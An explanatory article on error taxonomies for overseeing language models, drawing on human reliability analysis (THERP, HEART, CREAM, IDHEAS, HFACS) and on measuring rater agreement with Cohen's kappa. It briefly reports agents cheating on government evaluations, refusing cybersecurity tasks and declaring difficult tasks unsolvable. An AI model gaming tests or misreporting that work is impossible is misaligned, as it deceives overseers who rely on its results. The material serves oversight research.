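# Error taxonomies for language model reasoning and their use in oversight

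## What is an error taxonomy, and why would an overseer want one?

An error taxonomy is a set of named, defined categories for sorting failures. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have classified human mistakes since at least the 1980s, and practitioners of human reliability analysis choose remedies according to the type of error. Researchers now build similar taxonomies for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because these models increasingly carry out long tasks with nobody watching each step. An overseer, such as a hospital, a software company or a government testing body, is still responsible for the work. A taxonomy is meant to help the overseer understand what goes wrong, in addition to how often.

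In an invented example, a doctor asks a language model for a single dose of a children's medicine for a child who weighs 18 kg. The model writes that the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and that a single dose may not exceed 240 mg. It then multiplies 18 by 15 and answers 270 mg. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is 30 mg over the limit the model stated.

Real models make mistakes close to this one. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about over-the-counter painkillers. One question, from Reddit, was about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, approved it. The total equalled the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but the model did not check the separate limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) uses the term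 "Compositional Collapse" for the exact pattern in the invented case, in which a model explicitly notices a required part of a problem, then drops or misapplies it.

### Four ways to describe one failure

The most direct description of the dosing failure is that the model stated a constraint and then dropped it. This label describes the error's visible form, so anyone who can read the model's working can apply it without a theory of how the model operates. But the same label would also cover a travel plan that mentions a client's budget and then exceeds it, and the two failures may not have the same cause or respond to the same fix.

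A description by mechanism would name the process that produced the error, which is much harder to identify from the written working. The psychologist James Reason points out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that a person who leaves out a step may have disregarded it when forming the plan, planned it and then forgotten, left it out while acting, or failed to notice the gap on a later check. The same difficulty can arise with a language model, even if it does not have the same stages. The model may have copied the limit from a reference sheet without setting up a comparison, compared the two numbers incorrectly, or repeated the most recent figure in the last line. All of these could produce the same written working. That working may also not be a faithful record of the computation, in which case reading it more closely will not show which process caused the error.

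Reason gives at least as much weight to context, the conditions that made an error likely, because working conditions are easier to change than human cognition. He cites British studies of trains passing red signals, which found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the incidents. That suggests badly placed signals more than careless drivers. In the dosing case, the context might be a limit placed in a footnote of a long reference sheet and listed by age when the dose goes by weight. An overseer can easily test such a guess on a model, though not on a nurse, by moving the footnote to the top, running the same request a few hundred times, and counting the errors.

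The last way to describe the error is by where a fix would act. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the prescribed number with the maximum and hold back anything above it. This limit check would work whichever mechanism caused the error. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) group their categories by whether the fix belongs in the harness (the software around a model that feeds it instructions and runs its tools), in the role that one model plays within a team, or in the model's knowledge of the task. Their evidence that the grouping itself matters is weak. On two tests it beat a flat list of categories by 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points, and neither gap was statistically conclusive.

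A taxonomy has to choose among these descriptions, or at least keep them apart. If one list contained "constraint dropped", "misleading reference sheet" and "no limit check", the dosing failure would belong under all three, and two careful people could file it differently without either being wrong. The right choice depends on the use. To prevent the next overdose, it is probably enough to describe the failure by where it could be fixed, but that description doesn't help much in predicting the model's other errors. If the limits a model writes down often fail to constrain its final answers, the same model may note a penicillin allergy and then prescribe penicillin, and a check on milligrams won't catch that.

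### Agents, transcripts, monitors and model judges

A person could read the working in the dosing case in ten seconds. Much of the work that overseers now worry about is far longer, because agents do it. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the British and American government testing bodies and several research groups, adds that an agent runs in a loop and decides for itself how to accomplish the task.

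A transcript is the written record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, messages and tool calls. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In the dosing case, the outcome is a prescription for 270 mg. Only the transcript shows that the model had already written down the limit, so a label like "constraint dropped" has to be based on the transcript.

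Language models produce transcripts faster than people can read them. The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models to complete 71 cybersecurity exercises. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

Overseers therefore need monitors. A monitor is any person, program or model that reads transcripts or outputs to catch failures, either while the agent works or afterwards. Simple programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they miss failures their programmers did not foresee. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few refusals but missed others because models word them in many ways. A model judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or label another model's transcript, handles varied wording better.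 But its verdicts can change between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

Such judges are already in regular use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it used AI tools to find cases where agents had cheated on its tests. With *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long agent runs, the user defines the categories and language models use them to label the transcript. Here the taxonomy is part of the judge's instructions, so any vagueness in a definition carries over into the labels.

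### The claim to be tested

One reason for an overseer to sort failures into categories, rather than rely on a general check such as a second model that rereads every transcript for anything wrong, is that failures with the same score can need quite different treatment. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several others gave up on difficult tasks, stating in effect in around 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable. Two more called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn. A pass rate counts all of this as failure, but more training in cybersecurity would do little for an agent that refuses.

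Kousar and colleagues found something similar with painkillers. GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had nearly the same accuracy, 54.3% and 53.0%. But GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2% of the doses it should have prohibited, compared with 14.0% for the Qwen model, a difference that would matter a great deal to a pharmacist choosing between them.

The claim is that failures fall into stable kinds, that these kinds have different remedies, and that an overseer who knows them can target checks and fixes instead of applying one general check to everything. People in medicine have long made the same claim about human error. Skrisovska, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring medical error taxonomies and human factors in simulation-based healthcare education*, write that different types of error require tailored interventions and that a well-structured taxonomy can guide the choice. They take this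 as a premise; their study surveyed 124 trainees and 13 tutors about the errors they saw on simulation courses and did not test any remedies.

The painkiller study comes a little closer to a test, because Kousar and colleagues also tried two kinds of help. The first was a checklist that had the models check the dose, the timing and any missing information. It made them more cautious, so they approved fewer prohibited doses and more often recognised questions that couldn't be answered as asked, though overall accuracy sometimes fell. The second was a sheet of drug facts, which raised accuracy but could lead models to overlook missing information. Different errors did therefore respond to different help, as the claim requires. But nobody in the study diagnosed a model's errors first and then picked the help to match, which is the step an overseer would want a taxonomy for. Five of the eight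 models were also fairly small, with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

Four conditions have to hold for the claim to be of practical use:

1. Overseers can find the failures, including those that look like successes. A prescription for 270 mg raises no alarm unless something compares it with 240.
2. Different raters give the same failure the same label. Otherwise a change in the counts may only reflect a change of reader.
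3. The label connects to a cause, at least where the remedy depends on the cause. A limit check does not depend on it, but retraining the model probably would.
4. Each category has a remedy that works, and that does better than the general check for the same effort.

These conditions can conflict. Finer categories might come closer to identifying causes, but they are harder to apply. Skrisovska and colleagues warn that some classification systems overwhelm healthcare staff, who may then underreport errors or file them wrongly.

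### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

Agreement between raters is the easiest of these conditions to measure, but the obvious measure is misleading. In a hypothetical example, two raters each read the same 100 failed transcripts and decide whether each failure was a dropped constraint or something else.

| | Rater B: dropped constraint | Rater B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: dropped constraint | 2 | 4 | 6 |
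| Rater A: something else | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The raters' agreement on 92 of 100 transcripts is less impressive than it sounds, because they would have agreed on 94 if Rater B had labeled every transcript "something else" without reading any of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates:

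κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each rater chooses "dropped constraint" 6% of the time and "something else" 94% of the time. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree with probability 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For the Rater B who read nothing, kappa would be exactly 0.

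Kappa is low here because the category is rare. If the raters had agreed on 46 dropped constraints and 46 other failures, and still disagreed on eight, raw agreement would again be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with two vets who judged from an eye examination whether dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 88% of left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. Rebalancing the data while keeping agreement at 88% raised kappa to 0.77.

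Some statisticians consider this a defect in kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. They recommend another statistic, AC1, which was 0.88. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) similarly defends its human raters, who agreed on 68–77% of items with kappas of only 0.09 to 0.28 (in a version of the statistic for more than two raters). The majority verdict was the same for about 80% of the items, so chance agreement was already high.

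They have a point, since a low kappa on a lopsided sample does not prove that the raters were guessing. For oversight, though, the low kappa may be the more useful warning. In Zec and colleagues' data, one rater put no trials in the community category, while the other two put four and six there. An AC1 of 0.88 does not reveal that disagreement, and a rare category may be the one an overseer is looking for.

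Kowalska and colleagues describe a simple safeguard, which is to report agreement separately for each category. Agreement on a category is twice the number of cases where both raters chose it, divided by that same figure plus the number of disagreements. For the dogs' left eyes, this gave 94% on passes and 22% on fails. In the invented table, it gives 96% for "something else" and 33% for "dropped constraint". Having more of the rare cases also helps, and Dubois and colleagues advise oversampling categories that are uncommon but critical. Oversampling changes the mix of cases and therefore kappa, so a kappa from an oversampled set is not comparable with one from ordinary traffic. The usual verbal grades, such as "fair" or "good", do not solve this problem, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for them somewhat arbitrary.

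A high kappa does not show that the labels are right. Cemri and colleagues require a kappa of at least 0.75 between model judges before they use a taxonomy, and they note that passing this test shows only that the judges apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct. Two raters who both labeled the dosing failure an "arithmetic error" would agree fully, but both would be wrong, because the multiplication was correct (18 times 15 is 270).

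## How does human reliability analysis classify errors and choose remedies?

Human reliability analysis is a branch of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task and looks for ways to reduce failures. It developed largely in the nuclear industry, where engineers who calculate the risk of an accident need a failure probability for the operator as well as for the pumps and valves. In a month of searching for their *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 tools and acronyms and judged 17 of them potentially useful in hazardous industries. The methods differ considerably in their calculations, but much of their vocabulary for why people err comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and from James Reason.

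### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control what they do. Skill-based behaviour is practised routine that needs little attention, such as a nurse drawing up a syringe. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, for example "use the children's sheet for anyone under 12". In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from what they know about the situation.

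Reason built his error types on these levels. In Bolton's summary of the scheme (*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, 2017), a person who makes a slip knows how to do the task and intends to do it correctly, but carries it out wrongly because of a problem with attention. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong because the person misapplied a rule or lacked the knowledge to form a proper plan. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. Reason groups lapses with slips, as failures to carry out a sound plan, but *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts them under planning, with mistakes. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule.

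Suppose that a nurse, and not a language model, had given the child 270 mg when the limit was 240 mg. Any of these types could fit:

| What happened | Type | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse compared the dose with the wrong line of the sheet | Slip | Print the limit next to the dose, or have software compare them |
| A phone call interrupted the nurse, who then forgot to compare | Lapse | Protect the nurse from interruptions; add a box to tick |
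| The nurse applied the rule for adults | Rule-based mistake | Clarify the rule and train staff on when it applies |
| The nurse had never used the drug and did not know it had a maximum | Knowledge-based mistake | Teach the pharmacology, or provide someone to consult |
| The nurse knew the limit but skipped the comparison, as everyone on the ward does when it is busy | Violation | Change the staffing, the supervision or the rule |

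The patient's chart would show 270 mg in every case, so somebody has to talk to the nurse before choosing a row.

Retraining is a sensible response to the two mistakes. It does little for a slip, because a slip by definition happens to someone who already knows the task, and a course on dose limits would teach that nurse nothing new. Extra practice could even make some slips more likely. Bolton describes a slip in which something captures a person's attention and they do a similar but better-rehearsed action instead of the right one, and practicing the usual routine more would presumably increase that risk. The oil and gas group HPOG, in *Managing Human Failures*, warns against relying on training to deal with slips and lapses.

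Changing the task or the equipment is usually more promising than retraining people. Designers can add a forcing function, which blocks the next step until the person has completed the current one. People tend to forget any step that remains after they have what they came for. Retraining customers would be hopeless, so many cash machines return the card before they release the money.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz linked errors to remedies more directly. According to Xiao and colleagues, one of his four error types was errors that better training or instructions could prevent. The remedy is obvious from the label, but the analyst has to work out what would have prevented the error before applying the label.

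### THERP: adding up the steps

Reason's types help to explain an error after it has happened. An engineer assessing a reactor also needs to know how often errors will happen, and the first method for this to come into broad use was the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final version in 1983. An analyst using THERP treats the operator much as an engineer treats a component with a known failure rate:

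1. Break the task into small steps.
2. Look up an error probability for each step in the handbook's tables. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis* gives the example of choosing the wrong control from an array on a panel.
3. Adjust each probability for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or a poor display.
4. Allow for dependence, meaning that one error can make another more likely.
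5. Draw a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, including the points where someone could notice an error and recover from it.
6. Add the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

In an example with invented numbers, the ward nurse has a 0.003 probability of misreading the dose limit and a 0.005 probability of miscalculating the dose. The analyst doubles the second probability to 0.01 because the ward is noisy. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is then 1 − (0.997 × 0.99), or about 0.013. For probabilities this small, the handbook permits adding the two instead, which gives practically the same answer.

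A second nurse then checks the result. If this nurse works independently and misses one error in ten, the chance of a wrong dose reaching the child drops to 0.0013. But a nurse who trusts a colleague's arithmetic may check less carefully. If the second nurse misses half the errors, the chance is 0.0065, five times as high. A quiet ward would lower that only to about 0.004, so on these figures the hospital should first make the check independent.

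Bell and Holroyd note that THERP emphasizes recovery more than most other methods, and the example shows why that is useful. But an analyst can finish the calculation without learning why the nurse misread the sheet. Swain's basic division, between errors of omission (leaving out a required action) and errors of commission (doing something wrong or unnecessary), also describes what the person did rather than why. THERP is good at showing which step needs protection, but much less helpful for deciding what form the protection should take.

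It is also laborious. Swain wrote that applying it in full takes considerable time from a team that includes a human reliability specialist, systems analysts and plant staff. He later produced a shorter version for the NRC, which analysts commonly use to screen for tasks that warrant the full analysis.

### HEART: multiplying by the conditions

Jerry Williams, then at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, proposed a much quicker method in 1985, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a base error probability, rather than breaking it into small steps. The analyst then picks those that apply from a list of 38 "error-producing conditions".

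Each condition has a maximum multiplier, the most by which it could raise the error rate. In the review by Bell and Williams (2016), *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, these range from about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task to about 1.2 for ill health. Conditions seldom apply in full, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

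assessed effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

error probability = base probability × the product of all the assessed effects

Bell and Holroyd give an example in which an operator has to restore a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The base error probability for this type of task is 0.003. Three conditions apply: the operator is inexperienced, has to use a technique opposite to the one already learned, and misjudges the risk. The last column below is an addition to their example and shows the error probability if only that row's condition were removed.

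| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Assessed effect | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 | 0.061 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | (6 − 1) × 1.0 + 1 = 6.0 | 0.018 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | (4 − 1) × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 | 0.032 |

With all three conditions present, the operator's probability of error is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4, which is about 0.11, or roughly one in nine.

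Here, redesigning the procedure so that it no longer contradicts what operators have learned elsewhere would cut the error rate to a sixth. Giving the inexperienced operator more experience, the obvious remedy, would cut it by less than half. To do as well without the redesign, the plant would have to eliminate both the inexperience and the misjudgement of risk. An analyst can therefore choose a remedy by finding the condition with the largest effect. Williams attached suggested remedial measures to the conditions so that the analyst could estimate the benefit of each during the assessment.

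The relevant figure is the assessed effect, not the maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity can multiply errors by up to 17, but if the analyst judges that only 5% of it applies, its assessed effect is 1.8, the same as that of inexperience in the table.

That judgement of proportion is the subjective part of the method. If a second analyst judged that the opposite-technique condition applied only by half, its effect would be 3.5 and the final probability 0.064. Misjudged risk, at 3.4, would then be almost as good a target for a remedy. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors could reach very different figures for the same task. They also warn that an analyst may count some conditions twice, because the description of the task already implies them.

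Multiplication also causes trouble at the top of the scale. HPOG gives a base probability of 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, and time pressure can multiply that by 11. The result is 1.76, which is impossible as a probability, so the analyst records 1, or certain failure. A later NRC method called SPAR-H has a correction for this. With a base probability *p* and a combined multiplier *m*, its formula is:

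error probability = *pm* / (*p*(*m* − 1) + 1)

For the same two numbers, the correction gives 1.76 / 2.6, or about 0.68. This keeps the answer below 1, but the inputs are too rough for the difference between 0.68 and 1 to mean much.

Bell and Williams checked the multipliers against the research literature. They assessed some 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 met their criteria, and concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose as they stood. However, the 32 include conditions for which they found no new evidence either way, and Williams was reviewing his own method. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They raised the one for unnecessary extra team members from 1.03 to 1.2 based on a single new study, in which learner drivers failed their test more often with another candidate in the car. They also added distraction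 as a condition, with a multiplier of up to 4, and said they were somewhat surprised that the figure was not far larger.

### CREAM: separating the form of an error from its causes

HEART's conditions are causes of a sort, but the method has no separate list of the forms that the resulting errors take. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, thought analysts should keep an error's cause separate from its form. He borrowed terms from biology, calling the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype.

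Hollnagel's phenotypes, which Bolton tabulates, are departures from a planned sequence of actions. The simple ones include starting too early or too late, leaving an action out, repeating the last one, and performing an action not in the plan. Others are combinations, such as swapping two neighbouring steps, which counts as a skip forward followed by a jump back. Assigning these phenotypes, like labelling the model's dosing failure "constraint dropped", requires only a copy of the plan, not a theory of what caused the error internally.

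In 1998 Hollnagel used both lists in the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, or CREAM. An analyst investigating an incident starts from the visible form of the error and works back to possible causes in the person, the technology and the organisation. To predict errors, the analyst judges how much control people are likely to have over the situation. Hollnagel's scale has four levels, from most control to least: strategic, where people plan ahead; tactical, where they follow procedures; opportunistic, where they react to whatever stands out; and scrambled, where they act more or less at random. The remedy for an operator near the bottom of the scale is to improve the working conditions that reduced their control, for example by giving them more time or fewer goals to pursue at once.

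According to Bolton, engineers have used Hollnagel's visible forms of error mainly in systems that monitor people for errors, in computer models that generate errors, and in devices that keep people on task. Bolton says Reason's cognitive causes have been more useful to designers who want to avoid the conditions that lead to error. This suggests that an overseer who can catch failures with one list of errors may need a different list to prevent them.

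Bolton also objects that schemes like Hollnagel's place the two classifications side by side without explaining how they are connected. He proposes starting from a formal model of the task, then recording where the person departed from it and what information they failed to attend to. This locates an omission within the task and at least partly explains it. The approach requires someone to write the formal model first, and it applies mainly to slips, since a person who has the wrong plan is not departing from the right one through inattention.

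### IDHEAS: from working conditions to a failed function

The NRC also tried to connect conditions, causes and failures. In 2006 its commissioners asked for either a single model of human reliability or guidance on which model to use when. Agency staff compared the existing methods with the results of simulator experiments, then combined what they saw as each method's strengths in the *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published in 2021. A working version, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, came out as a research letter in February 2020 and as a full report in October 2022.

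IDHEAS-ECA has five failure modes, one for each function that a task may require:

- **Detection:** noticing cues or gathering information.
- **Understanding:** fitting the information together to make sense of the situation.
- **Decision-making:** choosing a strategy, planning and weighing options.
- **Action execution:** carrying out the decision.
- **Coordination between teams:** for example, between a control room and workers elsewhere in the plant.

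Detection can succeed while understanding fails, as the NRC's example of a ruptured steam generator tube shows. No single instrument reveals the rupture, so the operator has to combine readings such as water levels and the radiation in several lines. The water levels may look normal because an automatic system is holding them steady, and an operator could read every gauge correctly and still miss the rupture. A louder alarm on one gauge would not help this operator much, but a display that brought the relevant readings together might.

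Each function involves several steps. To detect something, a person has to know what to look for, attend to the right source, recognise the signal, check it, and remember it or pass it on. These steps depend on what the NRC calls cognitive mechanisms, including attention, working memory and vigilance, which all have limits. Vigilance, for instance, weakens after a long period without a signal, so an operator who has watched a quiet panel for hours may not recognise a faint change and so fail to detect it.

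An analyst can find a remedy by tracing an error back to its cause. If an operator missed a signal because their vigilance faded, the plant could shorten the watch or make the signal stand out more, but neither change would help much if the operator was looking for the wrong thing.

NRC staff label failures by the five broader functions and use the mechanisms to explain them. The mechanisms are closest to the cause, but the NRC decided against using them as categories because they overlap too much. For example, vigilance is hard to separate from attention, and missing a signal that is too faint could count as a failure of perception or as a failure to filter out irrelevant information.

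The analyst describes the context using 20 performance-influencing factors (the NRC's term for performance-shaping factors), which cover the environment, the system, the personnel and the task. Three of them set a base error probability: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and whether reliable information is available. The other 17, such as noise, staffing and fatigue, adjust that probability by weights, similar to the conditions in HEART.

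Before calculating anything, the analyst has to write a description of the scenario, identify the tasks on which success depends, and decide which of the five functions could fail in each. The NRC warns that people who skip this work and go straight to the software may choose the wrong failure modes or count the same difficulty twice.

The calculation keeps failures of thought and action apart from failures of time:

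*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t)

*P*c is the probability that one of the functions fails even though there is enough time. *P*t is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. If *P*c were 0.02 and *P*t were 0.05, the overall probability of failure would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 0.069. Most of that risk comes from running out of time, so clearer instruments would help only if they also made the operators faster. The plant might do better to station the equipment closer to where the operators need it.

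### HFACS and HFIX: accidents and interventions

Training slides from the NRC distinguish prospective analysis, which looks for errors that have not happened yet, from retrospective analysis, which looks for the causes of an incident. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) belongs to the retrospective kind. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation accidents, drawing on Reason's idea that a front-line error usually has precursors elsewhere in the organisation. It has 18 categories on four levels, listed here as Chan and Li (2023) give them in *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management*:

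| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| 4. Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |
| 3. Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| 2. Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness; physical environment; technological environment |
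| 1. Unsafe acts | Decision errors; skill-based errors; perceptual errors; violations |

The investigator starts at the lowest level and works up. Suppose a crew tries to take off without setting the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Forgetting the flaps is a skill-based error. If the first officer noticed but did not speak up, the investigator adds a failure of crew resource management, aviation's term for how a crew communicates and shares work. A supervisor's decision to roster two tired pilots together would come under planned inappropriate operations, and a shortage of pilots under resource management. One accident can therefore have several labels, and the investigator does not have to choose between levels as they would between overlapping descriptions in a single list.

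HFACS does not supply remedies, so safety managers can use the Human Factors Intervention Matrix (HFIX) to choose them. HFIX is a grid of HFACS failure categories and five kinds of intervention. The invented entries below show how a manager would fill in the matrix for two kinds of unsafe act.

| Kind of intervention | Skill-based error: crew forgets the flaps after a radio call | Decision error: captain tries to land in a thunderstorm |
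|---|---|---|
| Organisational or administrative | Ban non-urgent calls during checks | Stop penalising crews for diverting |
| Human or crew | Practise restarting the checklist after an interruption | Train crews to judge storms from radar |
| Technology or engineering | Sound a warning if thrust rises with the flaps unset | Show dangerous winds on a cockpit display |
| Task or mission | Set the flaps before the busy period | Carry fuel for an alternative airport |
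| Operational or physical environment | Provide a place to stop and finish the checks | Install better wind sensors at the runway |

The manager then rates each idea for cost, acceptability, feasibility, effectiveness and sustainability.

In Reason's scheme, diagnosing an error as a slip more or less rules out retraining as a remedy. HFIX instead requires the manager to consider five kinds of remedy for every category of error, including those the manager would not otherwise have thought of. Chan and Li describe the aim as covering as many kinds of intervention, and meeting as many of the criteria, as possible. This is a good defence against prescribing a training course for everything. However, the manager chooses the remedy using ratings that depend on the manager's own judgement, not from the category itself.

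Investigators with many accident reports can also look for statistical associations between levels, such as whether skill-based errors tend to accompany inadequate supervision. If they find one, intervening at the higher level might prevent several kinds of error at once. But two labels can appear together for reasons other than cause and effect, such as the habits of the people who assign them.

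Chan and Li also object that all four levels of HFACS lie inside the organisation. It has no category for regulators, manufacturers or public attitudes to risk, so an investigator who relies only on HFACS will tend to propose internal solutions. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, urge the whole field to shift its attention from individual error to the failure of systems.

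### What the methods share

All of these methods depend on some description of how the task should go. Even in HFACS, which is used after an accident, the investigator needs to know what the crew should have done. *Hierarchical task analysis* (John Annett, 2003) describes a common way to produce such a description. The analyst divides a task into subtasks and specifies each one's goal, the conditions that trigger it, the actions it takes, and the feedback that shows the goal has been reached. For the nurse's final check, the goal is a dose no higher than the limit, the trigger is a calculated dose, and the action is to compare the two numbers. There is no feedback, so the nurse gets no signal if the comparison never happens. The analyst can find this weak point before anyone makes an error.

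The methods also rest on theories of how the worker functions, some much more detailed than others. THERP treats the operator much like a component with a failure rate, while IDHEAS has a detailed account of a person with limited attention and memory. The theory determines which conditions the analyst considers. Because people get tired, HEART includes lost sleep, which increases errors by a factor of about 1.2 for every 24 hours. Lost sleep has no obvious counterpart in a language model, and experiments are needed to find out whether conditions such as distraction or unfamiliarity carry over.

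The methods also use a table, written or implied, to match causes to remedies. Williams wrote his out, while HFIX consists only of such a table with the cells left blank. THERP and IDHEAS-ECA mainly produce a probability, so the analyst has to infer the remedy from whichever step or condition raised that probability most.

The HEART calculation of a 0.018 error rate after the procedure is redesigned assumes that the redesign removes the entire sixfold effect and creates no new difficulty. Operators who have just mastered the old procedure might well find the new one confusing for a while. To know whether the remedy worked, the plant would have to count errors before and after the change.

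## How well have taxonomies of human error worked?

Counting errors before and after a change is useful only if people label the errors consistently, so many tests of these taxonomies have measured agreement between raters. Agreement has ranged from nearly perfect to little better than chance. Researchers have also compared analysts' predictions with what operators then did. Evidence that the taxonomies have reduced accidents is much harder to find.

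### An experiment with 147 codes

In 2005 the US armed forces agreed to use one version of HFACS, the four-level classification of accident causes, for all their accidents. Critics had said the original categories were too coarse to identify specific problems or suggest remedies. The military version therefore divides its 20 categories into 147 codes. Skill-based errors, for example, include "checklist error" and "breakdown in visual scan".

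O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested this version on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers. Each aviator read about one real accident and marked which of the 147 codes had contributed to it. Fifty-eight read about an aeroplane accident and 65 about a helicopter accident. They had practised with the system for two hours, and the exercise counted towards their course grade.

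The aviators agreed fairly well on what had not contributed to the accidents. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement in the aeroplane accident and 88% in the helicopter accident. But none of the 17 codes that at least half of the aviators chose (seven for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident) reached the threshold.

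O'Connor's measure compares the variation in the raters' answers with the variation that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no choice, it comes to roughly:

agreement = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of raters who chose the code. The measure is 0 if they split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous. About 89% of them have to give the same answer to reach the threshold of 0.6. For the aeroplane, 71% chose "checklist error", but it scored only 0.16. For the helicopter, 88% chose a code for inadequate command oversight, which scored 0.56 and just missed the threshold.

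This standard is strict, and the aviators were less divided on a few codes than the result suggests. But their agreement on rejected codes is less impressive than it looks, because many of those codes required little judgement. O'Connor points out that a rater can quickly dismiss 35 codes if weather, faulty technology and medical conditions clearly played no part.

The comparison with experts is more worrying. Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation agreed on a reference answer for each accident. They chose 21 codes for the aeroplane accident. The aviators agreed with the psychologists significantly more often than chance on only six of these codes, and disagreed significantly more often than chance on eight. For the helicopter accident, the aviators matched the psychologists on nine of 26 codes and disagreed significantly on another nine. The six matches for the aeroplane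 accident may be an overcount, because O'Connor elsewhere lists two of those codes among the ones most aviators rejected.

O'Connor suspected that overlapping definitions caused much of the trouble. "Overconfidence" has its own code, but the definition of "complacency" also mentions an attitude of overconfidence. In the helicopter accident, 86% of the aviators chose "overconfidence" and 80% chose "complacency", so at least about two-thirds must have chosen both. Anyone counting the codes later might mistake one problem for two. O'Connor thought at least a third of the codes could be removed, and doubted that even extensive training would produce acceptable agreement with so many codes.

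### The dispute over HFACS

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, judged the original system, without the fine codes, much more favourably. They recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops and asked them to classify 95 causes from real accident reports, five for each of 19 categories. The professionals did this straight after the training and again two weeks later. They were reasonably consistent with one another, and slightly more consistent with their own earlier answers. Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, co-wrote the study.

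A doctoral dissertation on the same experiment, Ergai's *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2013), reports more mixed results. Five of the 19 categories fell below the minimum for acceptable agreement. Three concerned supervision, and the other two were skill-based errors and decision errors. The low agreement on those last two is a serious weakness because they roughly correspond to slips and mistakes, which call for different remedies.

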